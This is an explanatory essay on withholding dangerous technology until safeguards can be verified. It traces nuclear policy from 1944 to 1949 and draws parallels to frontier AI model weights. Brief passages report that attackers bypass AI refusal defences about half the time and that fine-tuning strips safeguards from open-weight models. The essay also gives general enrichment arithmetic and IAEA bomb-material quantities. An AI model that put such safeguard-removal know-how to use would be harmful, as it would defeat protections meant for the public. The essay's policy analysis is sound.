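# Withholding Dangerous Technology Until Safeguards Can Be Verified

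## What it means to withhold a technology until safeguards exist

On 15 November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada promised to share detailed information about the industrial uses of atomic energy with other members of the United Nations as soon as anyone could devise "effective enforceable safeguards" against its use in weapons (Truman Library 1945). The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan three months earlier, and only those three countries knew how to build more.

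The promise is an early case of conditional sharing, in which the holder of a technology withholds it, or the knowledge of how to make it, until a stated safeguard is in place, and promises to share it afterwards. Governments later applied the idea to reactors and reactor fuel. Some virologists and AI companies have applied it to their own findings, and by 2026 it had also been applied to frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

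Permanent secrecy differs from withholding a technology until safeguards exist, because nothing the other side does will ever release the information. Truman and the two prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, conceded at the outset that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) interprets this to mean that any barrier between military and civilian use would have to consist of political bargains rather than secrecy. Open publication releases information without conditions. The three leaders favoured it for basic science, much of which was already public, so one policy can publish at one level and withhold at another.

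Sharing first and inspecting later still requires inspections but reverses the order in which each side must give something up. The recipient gets its reactor now and accepts inspectors once the reactor is running. The supplier then has less to bargain with, since about all it can still threaten is to stop further deliveries.

### Why the civilian and the harmful uses overlap

A supplier only needs to withhold a technology until safeguards exist if it can't share the peaceful uses without also sharing the dangerous ones. This is mostly the case with atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written by five consultants to the US State Department, described work on peaceful atomic energy and work on bombs as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Such a technology is called dual-use because people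 can use largely the same methods for civilian or harmful purposes.

Reactors and bombs both depend on enriched uranium or on plutonium. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), and weapon-grade material is above 90. The same gas centrifuges can produce either. They spin a uranium gas at very high speed, the slightly heavier uranium-238 moves outward, and the gas near the axis, now a little richer in uranium-235, goes on to the next centrifuge.

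How much of the bomb-maker's work does a civilian plant do along the way? The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026), gives the arithmetic. If a plant loses no uranium, the ratio of feed to product is

$F/P=(x_p-x_t)/(x_f-x_t)$

where $x_p$, $x_f$ and $x_t$ are the fractions of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. With 0.3 per cent left in the waste, a kilogram of 5 per cent reactor fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium. A kilogram of 93 per cent bomb material takes 232. Now suppose the plant makes its bomb material by way of reactor fuel. When it reaches 5 per cent, those 232 kilograms have already shrunk to 19.7, so more than nine-tenths of the original mass is out of the way, and Holdren puts 71 per cent of the total separation effort in the past.

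He also estimates that one large power reactor needs about 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges to keep it in fuel. On his figures the same machines could instead produce the material for roughly fifteen bombs a year of the simplest design, or thirty of a more efficient one. (That is material only. Building the weapon is further work, and his range for that stage is a month to a year.)

Reactors produce plutonium as they run, because uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over the following days. Some of it remains in the spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it for new fuel or for weapons. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, gives 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out the making of a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the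 figure is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235.

AI has a comparable overlap, though the technology is physically very different. Developers train a model by running a program that works through an enormous body of text or other data and adjusts billions of numbers to improve the model's outputs. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Training a frontier model takes very large quantities of specialised chips, which makes chips the part of the AI industry that most resembles enrichment equipment, but running the finished model takes far fewer.

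A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and let customers send requests over the internet, which is called structured access. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Either way, the same weights serve good and bad purposes. People can adapt published weights for uses ranging from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by the think tank CFG.

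### Four parts of a bargain

A proposal for conditional sharing must specify what the holder withholds, what safeguard the holder requires, who certifies that the safeguard is in place, and what the holder promises in return. Many proposals are precise about one or two of these and vague about the rest.

A holder can withhold basic science, practical know-how, materials and equipment, or access to a running system. Basic science is the hardest to withhold, because competent scientists elsewhere can rediscover it. Withholding know-how delays others. In a letter at the front of the report by Barnard and colleagues, a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, estimated that an early instalment of American information might save as much as one year for a country otherwise able to arm itself within five. Materials and equipment are easier to control, because somebody has to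 ship them. A supplier that sells access to a running system operates the system itself and sells only its output.

A holder can demand safeguards so strict that its promise to release the technology is empty. The signatories of 1945 admitted that no system of safeguards would by itself guarantee against a nation bent on aggression, and the IAEA does not claim absolute assurance and aims for "credible assurances". So a holder that insists on certainty has in effect chosen permanent secrecy. Any other holder has to decide how much failure to tolerate, and the proposals seldom include a number.

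Someone also has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. The 1945 statement called for safeguards "acceptable to all nations" but named nobody to decide when they existed, which left every nation able to object. If the holder of the technology decides, its interests influence the decision, since a government with a monopoly has a reason to reject the safeguards and a company with a product to sell has a reason to approve them. The usual remedy is to rely on an outside agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them, and a supplier may not send those states nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, unless IAEA safeguards cover the material.

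Parties to that treaty undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use. This promise to recipients is generous but hard to enforce. The recipient's problem therefore mirrors the supplier's, because it opens its laboratories or gives up a weapons option now in return for another party's promise of later exchange.

### Safeguards, verification and enforcement

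Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use of shared technology or reveal it in time. Verification is checking whether a party is keeping its commitment, by means that don't depend on that party's word. Enforcement is what others do to a party they have caught breaking its commitment. Any one of the three can fail while the other two work. In the nuclear field, the IAEA uses "safeguards" to mean its verification work, which includes accounting for material, sending inspectors, and installing seals and cameras.

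An honest and competent check can confirm that a safeguard is in place and still find it too weak. AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reports that in tests, sophisticated attackers got past such defences about half the time when they had ten attempts.

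Verification fails when inspectors cannot tell a kept promise from a broken one. The classic nuclear worry is diversion, which means moving material or equipment supplied for peaceful use into a weapons programme. The IAEA lists ways a state might hide diversion, such as borrowing material from another site during an inspection or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. A state might also build an undeclared plant. Weak verification also hurts honest parties, because a country that has kept every promise gets no credit if it cannot show that it has.

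Verification is most useful when it is timely as well as accurate, detecting a violation early enough for others to respond before it succeeds. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state would need 7 to 10 days to make the metal parts of a bomb from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low enriched uranium. An annual inspection could therefore be adequate for a store of low enriched uranium but close to useless for a store of plutonium metal.

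Enforcement is the part people most often forget. Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the research institute RAND, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he also expects the consequences to outweigh his gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts the next step of the argument. If the injured side only restores the military balance that would have existed without the agreement, a violator who is caught ends up about where he would have been anyway, while one who escapes detection comes out ahead. Iklé summarized the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Deterrence therefore requires a penalty that leaves the violator worse off than before.

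Somebody also has to want to impose it. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had shown little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members little interest in Iraq. Both violations were known, but they threatened other countries.

### What a supplier can take back

Enforcement is much easier when sharing is revocable, meaning that the supplier can end it later. Sharing becomes irrevocable once the recipient has everything it needs to continue alone.

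Russia built Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, supplies its fuel and removes the fuel after use. If Russia stopped supplying fuel, the reactor would eventually stop too, and because the spent fuel goes back to Russia, the plutonium in it does not accumulate in Iran. By contrast, no government can withdraw the principle of the centrifuge, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains on its public website. But someone who has read that explanation is still very far from having a working enrichment plant.

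In AI, the same distinction applies between online access and downloaded weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, add a filter overnight, or close an account. These measures affect only future use, because customers keep the answers and code they already have. Published weights, unlike the centrifuge principle, give the recipient a finished product, and the developer no longer has these controls over it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy towards open-weight AI, no one can recall these models after release, and users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, a modest amount of further training. CFG adds that this takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

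If a supplier shares only what it can take back, the recipient may try to end its dependence on the supplier. Holdren lists a hedge against a Russian cutoff among the likely reasons for Iran's own enrichment programme, along with the option of a weapon and fuel for future reactors.

### Two difficulties

A rule of "safeguards first, sharing second" gives no usable instruction if nobody can check the safeguard. The holder can refuse forever, or it can share on trust and call the trust a safeguard. Barnard and colleagues noted in 1946 that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction, which gives nuclear inspectors a definite material to track from the mine onward. The group still concluded that inspection alone would not provide security while nations ran their own dangerous plants, partly because an inspector cannot look for a process he has never heard of. AI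 inspectors would start from a worse position in one respect, because copying a file of model weights leaves the original unchanged, whereas taking uranium from a store leaves less of it there.

The other difficulty is defection, which means breaking an agreed restraint, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage. Greed and aggression are the obvious motives, but Barnard and colleagues pointed to suspicion as a more troublesome one. A nation that merely suspects its neighbour of cheating has a strong incentive to start its own secret programme. Poor checking increases the suspicion, so each difficulty worsens the other. Since 1961, theorists have tried to specify when an agreement can survive under such conditions. Companies face a similar problem, because a firm that waits for a safeguard loses customers to competitors that don't wait.

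A single holder's restraint also works only for a limited time. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated that in late 2025 open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, a company that withholds a model until someone has built and checked the safeguards has perhaps a year before anyone can download a rough equivalent.

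## 1944–1946: the condition enters American policy and law

Before the United States had tested an atomic bomb, the people closest to the work expected other countries to catch up. In April 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told Truman in his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that it was "practically certain" America could not keep its lead indefinitely. Officials disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Some wanted to offer openness early in exchange for inspection. Others wanted to disclose nothing until a control system was running, and a few hoped to exploit the monopoly for as long as it lasted.

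### The case for early openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the Anglo-American bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) quoted his wartime memoranda to the two governments. In July 1944 he warned that without a timely agreement on control, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh a temporary advantage. By March 1945 he had a scheme in which all countries would have full access to scientific discoveries and every major industrial or military enterprise would be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would advise an international organisation, which would decide the conditions under which countries could use atomic energy in industry.

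Bohr thus said who would judge the safeguards, which the three leaders did not do in November 1945. He also treated openness as a large part of the safeguard, because a country whose factories are open to visitors has trouble preparing a weapon in secret.

Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea when they met at Hyde Park in September 1944. Their note of the meeting, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), records that the suggestion of informing the world with a view to international control "is not accepted". Tube Alloys was the British code name for the project. The two leaders also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

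Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, suspected that Roosevelt meant to keep the bomb between the United States and Britain and use it to control the peace. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush told James Conant that this might drive Russia to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. He thought complete scientific interchange among all countries would make a secret race less likely. The Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control* summarises the proposal that the two men put to Stimson at the end of September 1944. They expected the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They wanted free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military site in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded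 the proposal to Roosevelt.

Bush then tried the idea on a less secret subject, biological warfare. According to *Biological warfare Vannevar Bush's entering wedge* (2012), he and Conant worked openly on regulating it, but privately intended the work as a trial of the rules they would recommend for the bomb.

In the Franck Report of June 1945, a group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, opposed a surprise attack on Japan, partly because it would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control. They also wrote that a paper agreement would not be enough without efficient controls, since no nation could stake its existence on another's signature.

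On 6 June 1945, Stimson told Truman what the Interim Committee, a panel on atomic policy, had recommended. All countries would make their atomic work public, and an international committee with complete power to inspect would check that they had. According to the Department of Energy, Stimson insisted that the United States should under no conditions disclose secrets until that control existed. He admitted that the Soviets might not agree to the plan.

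### The Smyth Report and the line between science and know-how

A policy of withholding needs a line between what is secret and what is not, and the US government drew one within days of the bombing of Hiroshima. On 12 August 1945 it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, soon known as the Smyth Report. Smyth explained the physics of fission and described in general terms how to separate uranium-235 and make plutonium in reactors. He left out the design of the bombs and most of the engineering detail a builder would want.

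According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush and Conant had already told Stimson on 19 September 1944 that the government would have to release selected information, because a free country could not keep the secret for long. Publication also helped to protect the information that remained secret. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

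The censors reasoned that competent foreign scientists already knew most of the published material or could work it out. This test was sensible, but it didn't account for readers of the report also learning which methods had worked, which could save them from spending years on one that hadn't.

### Stimson's proposal to Moscow

Stimson changed his condition twice in the summer of 1945. In a paper he gave Truman in July at the Potsdam conference of the three main Allied leaders, he asked whether America could safely share its discovery under any system of control until Russia had put into effect a constitution protecting individual liberty. By 11 September he had abandoned that demand. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) and its covering letter, he argued that demanding internal change would make agreement less likely because the Soviets would resent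 it.

Stimson now wanted to approach Moscow directly, after talks with the British. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Russia and Britain did the same. It would impound the bombs it had if all three governments promised not to use one in war unless all agreed. It might also offer to exchange the benefits of future commercial and humanitarian uses. France, China and eventually the United Nations could join later. He thought a debate among many small nations would achieve nothing with the Soviets.

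Stimson compared two risks. If America approached Russia at once and Russia acted in bad faith, Russia might make bombs a little sooner. If America instead went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion would grow, a secret arms race would follow, and a lasting agreement might never be possible. Stimson judged the second risk greater, writing that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". Whether Russia needed four years or twenty to build the bomb mattered less to him than whether it was a willing partner when it succeeded.

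The plan had a serious gap, because Stimson did not explain how anyone would check that Russia had stopped work. His successor, Robert Patterson, later described the plan as including a "right of visitation", but the memorandum contains no provision for inspection. Stimson proposed a bargain of simultaneous pledges that relied on trust, whereas Bohr, Bush and Conant had proposed inspectors.

### The Cabinet of 21 September

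Truman took the question to his Cabinet on Stimson's last day in office. According to the brief notes of the meeting in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said there was no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Dean Acheson, representing the State Department, agreed and saw no alternative. He argued in a memorandum to Truman, now in the President's Secretary's Files, that secrecy was both futile and dangerous.

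Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson led the opposition. He asked whether America would give everything and receive nothing, and recalled how the country had scrapped much of its navy and then slept until Japan attacked. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to go on carrying "a big stick". Abe Fortas, speaking for the Interior Department, raised a problem for both sides. He said that protecting the bomb secret would hinder industrial use of atomic energy, but that the secret would soon get out once industry used the principles.

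According to the notes, six speakers plainly agreed with Stimson's plan, three opposed it, and three wanted to wait, though one of those three said he agreed with Stimson in substance. Support was broad, but several supporters ran agencies with no part in weapons policy. The notes therefore only partly support the Department of Energy's later description of the Cabinet as "unenthusiastic" about the plan.

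It is also unclear what they were supporting. Truman interrupted to say he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge. Patterson had to point out afterwards, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, that Stimson had never proposed to reveal how to make the weapons. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, which relayed a *New York Times* story, described the plan more crudely still, as a proposal by the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. The same story attributed a different condition to the Army and Navy, that nobody should be told until someone discovered an antidote.

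James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, objected that the bomb was "the property of the American people" and that no government should give it away without their approval. The Department of Energy reports that in polls in late September, some 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. The questions were about "secrets", so the figures are weak evidence of what Americans thought of Stimson's actual offer, a mutual halt. They do show that any president who asked Congress for permission to share would face strong opposition.

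### From Byrnes's doubts to the Agreed Declaration

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not make the Soviets easier to deal with, as Secretary of State James Byrnes had hoped it would. At a conference in London in September, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the meeting achieved little. Byrnes came home wanting to delay any talks on control. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) for 10 October, he said that the powers must first see whether they could work out a decent peace, and Forrestal asked whether America was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

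Two weeks later Byrnes gave a better reason for his doubts. According to the State Department's minutes of 23 October, he agreed with Patterson that cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. American representatives could hardly move around Romania and Bulgaria, he said, and conditions in the Soviet Union were considerably worse. He had asked J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, whether full inspection was possible there. Oppenheimer eventually conceded that the situation was "pretty bad".

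With the British and Canadian leaders about to arrive, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy. Bush proposed three stages. Nations would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical and industrial information freely while setting up an inspection system. In the last stage, they would all agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

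Byrnes also wanted to know what America should do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, suggested that the country keep producing bomb material but announce at a suitable point that it would store the material as plain bars, for later use in power plants. It would invite international inspectors to see the bars once a workable inspection system existed. Turning the bars into weapons would take time, which would give other countries some warning. The plan would have placed a check on the country that already held the technology. The Declaration of 15 November, which Bush largely drafted, contains no such pledge.

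Its nine paragraphs, in the text held by the Truman Library, build up to the condition gradually. In the first, the three countries state that there is no adequate military defence against the new weapons, which ruled out the Army and Navy's antidote. They announce their initiative in the second and warn in the third that only the prevention of war gives complete protection. In the fourth they offer to exchange basic science and scientists at once with any nation that "will fully reciprocate". In the fifth they note that the basic information is already public, largely thanks to the Smyth Report, and promise to release more.

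Paragraph 6 withholds the industrial detail. Paragraph 7 proposes a United Nations commission to make recommendations on scientific exchange, control of atomic energy, elimination of atomic weapons, and safeguards "by way of inspection and other means". Under paragraph 8, the commission would work in stages, each of which must succeed before the next begins. The suggested first stage is scientific exchange, and the second is full knowledge of the world's raw materials. Paragraph 9 calls for the rule of law and support for the United Nations.

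### Whether anyone could have met the condition

Paragraph 6 makes industrial sharing wait for effective safeguards, although the leaders admit in paragraph 3 that no safeguards can provide a guarantee against a determined nation. The conflict is plainer in the version that Herbert Morrison read to the House of Commons the same day, printed in Hansard (1945). An extra clause in its paragraph 3 adds that this is so "particularly since" military and industrial uses depend largely on the same methods, which is also why safeguards were needed.

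If "effective" meant a guarantee, the condition could not be met, because the leaders had said three paragraphs earlier that safeguards could not provide one. Paragraph 7 supports a more charitable reading, since there they ask for safeguards to protect honest states "against the hazards of violations and evasions". An inspection system could do that by exposing violations in time, but the leaders did not say how early, or how likely, detection had to be.

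The other words in paragraph 6 make the condition even harder to meet. Safeguards had to be "enforceable", and enforcing anything against the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant at least threatening a major war. They had to be "reciprocal", so American plants would have needed inspectors too. And they had to be "acceptable to all nations", which gave every government a veto. But the leaders drop universal acceptance when they restate the condition at the end of the paragraph, where they promise to share as soon as effective enforceable safeguards "can be devised". Under that wording, a sound design might have met the condition before anyone put it into practice.

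So the strict version was close to impossible. The loose version required the Soviet government to be willing to admit inspectors, and Byrnes had good reason in 1945 to doubt that it would. It also required the American government to be willing to accept a design it had not seen working.

The order of the stages made things worse. Bush's plan had put industrial exchange in the middle, but the Declaration did not assign it to any stage. In December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow and agreed to propose a United Nations commission along these lines. TIME's *International Safety in a Package* described the four tasks of paragraph 7 as successive stages, with effective inspection last, after the elimination of atomic weapons. If inspection had to wait for disarmament, and the sharing of industrial knowledge had to wait for inspection, the promised reward would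 come only at the end. Even so, Byrnes met strong opposition in the Senate, and negotiators at the United Nations later disagreed over the order of the stages.

American officials expected their monopoly on the bomb to end but disagreed about when. Groves thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build one. Stimson's expert advisers had estimated four to twenty years, and Patterson told his colleagues in October that the secret of how to build the bomb would last only five to fifteen. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which was early by all these estimates except Bush and Conant's.

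### Section 10 of the Atomic Energy Act

Congress made the condition law in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August. The statement of purpose in section 1 closely copies the Declaration and provides for sharing practical industrial information, on a reciprocal basis, as soon as effective and enforceable safeguards "can be devised".

Section 10(a)(1) is much stricter than the Declaration. It allowed "no exchange of information with other nations" on industrial uses until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective and enforceable international safeguards "have been established". The safeguards now had to exist, not just be designed. The Declaration had not said who would decide whether the condition was met, and the section gave that decision to the legislature of the country with the monopoly. A joint resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs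 the President's signature.

The Act also created a new kind of secret, called "restricted data". The term covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and using that material to generate power. Such data was restricted from the moment it existed, whereas ordinarily an official has to decide that a document is secret. The restriction lasted until the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body of five members, decided it could publish the data without harming national security. Because the definition included power production, it covered much of what the Declaration had promised to share one day.

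Penalties depended on intent. A person who passed on restricted data intending to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Someone who intended only to secure an advantage for a foreign nation could get up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. Someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used in either way could get up to ten years and a $10,000 fine. Congress made no exception for friendly countries, so an advantage to Britain counted as much as an advantage to the Soviet Union. It required the Attorney General to direct any prosecution personally.

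The same Act set up a system of conditional sharing inside the United States. The Commission was to distribute fissionable material for research in amounts too small for a bomb. It could inspect the work, and it had to recall material from anyone who used it in ways they had not declared. It could also revoke licences for industrial use at any time. Congress evidently thought limited, supervised and revocable sharing safe enough for people under American jurisdiction. The Act offered foreigners no intermediate step, and it also barred the Commission from distributing fissionable material to any foreign government.

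There was a case for letting Congress decide, since somebody had to, no international agency yet existed, and Forrestal's point about public consent was fair in a democracy. But other governments now had no way to qualify for the exchange by their own conduct. Congress set no standard for "effective", no date for a review, and no procedure for other countries to present evidence. A state could open every laboratory it had and still have to wait for a vote by politicians who had overwhelmingly opposed sharing when polled the previous autumn. They could also withhold the vote for reasons unrelated to safeguards, such as commercial advantage or an election.

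Section 8 provided another way to lift the Act's restrictions, because a treaty approved by the Senate, or an international agreement approved by Congress, would override any conflicting part of the Act. This again left the decision to the United States, but negotiators could at least have settled the terms with the other side first.

Congress never passed the joint resolution, and in 1954 it replaced the Act. In the meantime, the ban applied to Britain. Roosevelt had promised the British at Hyde Park full collaboration after the war in both military and commercial work, but that promise gave them no legal protection because section 8 covered only arrangements made after the Act became law.

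## 1946–1949: the dispute over whether control or disarmament comes first

The United Nations General Assembly created its Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out the control system that the three leaders had called for two months earlier. The eleven members of the Security Council sat on it, together with Canada. Bertrand Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986), counted more than 200 meetings before the Commission reported in May 1948 that it could get no further. (He attended as scientific adviser to the French delegation.)

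The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted atomic energy without atomic weapons, but they disagreed about the order of steps. The United States wanted a working control system before it scrapped its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs scrapped first.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Acheson's committee asked its five consultants to write a plan for the American delegate to take to the Commission. The consultants were Oppenheimer, three industrial executives, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. They worked almost full-time for seven weeks, visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and finished on 16 March 1946. People soon called the result *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

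Barnard and colleagues unanimously rejected inspection as the only safeguard on national plants, partly for technical reasons. Inspectors might face processes they had never heard of. They would also have to watch every step from the mine to the weapon, on every possible route, because no single checkpoint would be reliable enough.

The consultants gave more weight to the human problems. They cited an estimate that it would take 300 inspectors to have any real hope of preventing diversion from one diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. Those inspectors would question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Few able scientists would want a job spent largely looking for bad faith. The consultants expected Americans to find the inspectors as obnoxious as anyone else would. Sooner or later some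 official would obstruct, bribe or threaten an inspector, or be accused of it, and a technical check would become a political dispute.

They proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material, and would do all research on atomic explosives. Nations would keep the safer activities, such as small research reactors and radioactive tracers for medicine, under the Authority's licence and inspection. Goldschmidt called the scheme "an embryo of world government".

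International ownership would make the inspector's job much simpler. If only the Authority could run enrichment plants, any other plant would be a violation in itself. Inspectors would not have to prove that a nation was misusing a lawful plant, for which the evidence might be a small discrepancy in the accounts. The consultants wanted "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other nations to act, and they thought ownership would supply them. The Authority would still have to look for hidden plants, but its control of uranium would help.

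A country could also seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. The consultants accepted this risk because a seizure would be an open act of aggression, and they proposed to spread the plants among many countries so that the others would have plants to seize in response. They also believed that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period written for its lessons about later technologies such as AI, point out that this is not technically possible. Some of the activities on the "safe" list were therefore more dangerous than the consultants thought.

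### What to disclose, and when

The plan required the United States to give up its secrets gradually. In the covering letter, Acheson's committee described at least four points at which the country would disclose them. Delegates at the United Nations talks would get the theory they needed to judge whether the proposals could work. Once governments had set up the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science. It would get the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants. The design of the bomb would come last, when the Authority took over research on explosives. Physical control would pass to it in a similar order, from raw materials to plants to weapons.

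The Agreed Declaration, and the Act that Congress passed that summer, withheld industrial information until safeguards were finished. Under the consultants' plan, the Authority would receive each piece of information as it needed it to build the safeguards. If the safeguard is an organisation that needs the information to operate, the first rule prevents it from ever starting work.

Byrnes had said that nothing in the United Nations resolution compelled the United States to produce information. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants agreed but argued that the Commission could not begin its task unless some information was disclosed before the Authority existed. Delegates had to know the field well enough to recognise that the Americans had held back nothing relevant. A Soviet delegate who could not tell a safe activity from a dangerous one would have to take the American list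 on trust, which he had no reason to do.

The consultants also tried to estimate how much time a rival would save if it had the theory. It could rule out methods that did not work, settle parts of the design sooner, and carry out several steps at once. This might shorten its programme by "a year or so", they wrote, or might not shorten it significantly. They could not say which, because that depended on the rival's plans and on what it already knew. Either way, the rival would still need a major programme lasting many years. The United States would therefore be risking perhaps a year of its lead, which nearly everyone expected to be temporary.

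This was a reasonable argument for the first disclosure but hardly covered the later ones, about which the consultants were deliberately vague. They insisted that the Authority start with raw materials, surveying the world's uranium and getting control of it, because nothing else would work otherwise. They left almost everything after that to negotiation, including the date when the United States would stop making bombs. They wrote that the timing might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it could operate.

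A control system that the Soviet Union refused to join could not control the country that most worried the Americans, so a plan that Moscow would not accept could not work. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress by its research service, Wu (1972) makes a related criticism, faulting American officials for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet government required.

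The consultants did consider what Americans required, assuring readers that the bomb plants would stay on American soil throughout the transition so that the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" if the plan broke down. Because the State Department published the report, Soviet officials could also read this assurance.

### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

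Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch (1946) presented the American proposal, *The Baruch Plan*, at the Commission's first meeting on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority, though Zaidi and Dafoe note that he reduced its role in mining and refining in favour of private industry. He was also much firmer than the consultants about the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over its full know-how once an adequate control system was in "effective operation" and the members had fixed the punishments for violations.

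Baruch's main addition was punishment. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against a violator, including itself. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Violations therefore had to be detected promptly and acted on without long debate in the Security Council.

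Baruch was right that detection without enforcement would not deter anyone. But his clause removing the veto would probably not have helped against a great power. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on the historian Gregg Herken, judge it "probably strategically worthless", because the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, and governments could threaten war without a vote. The clause also did serious diplomatic harm. According to Goldschmidt, the veto had been a major condition of Soviet membership in the United Nations, and Baruch was asking Stalin to give it up in a body where nearly everyone sided with Washington.

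Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June. His *Draft international convention* would ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. Members would have to destroy existing weapons within three months and, within six months, pass laws to punish violations. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that he had also proposed two committees, one to consider exchanging information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials, and one to consider how to prevent harmful use, including through policing and sanctions. He stressed unanimity but did not explicitly mention the veto.

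Gromyko had not ruled out control, but he left it to a committee while setting a deadline for disarmament. The table shows the two sequences.

| Plan | When | Who gives up what | Main risk if the other side stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch | During the UN talks | The United States explains enough theory for delegates to judge the plan | A rival programme gains perhaps a year |
| Baruch | After ratification | Members admit the Authority's surveyors and put their uranium and thorium under its control; the United States gives it the information it needs to start | The Soviet Union has revealed its mines and some of its industry, and the United States still has its bombs |
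| Baruch | As later stages begin | Each country passes control of its dangerous activities to the Authority | The Soviet Union has given up its own programme, while the existing American plants remain on American soil |
| Baruch | Once the whole system works and the penalties are in force | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over the remaining know-how | The United States has no bombs and depends on the Authority to catch a secret programme |
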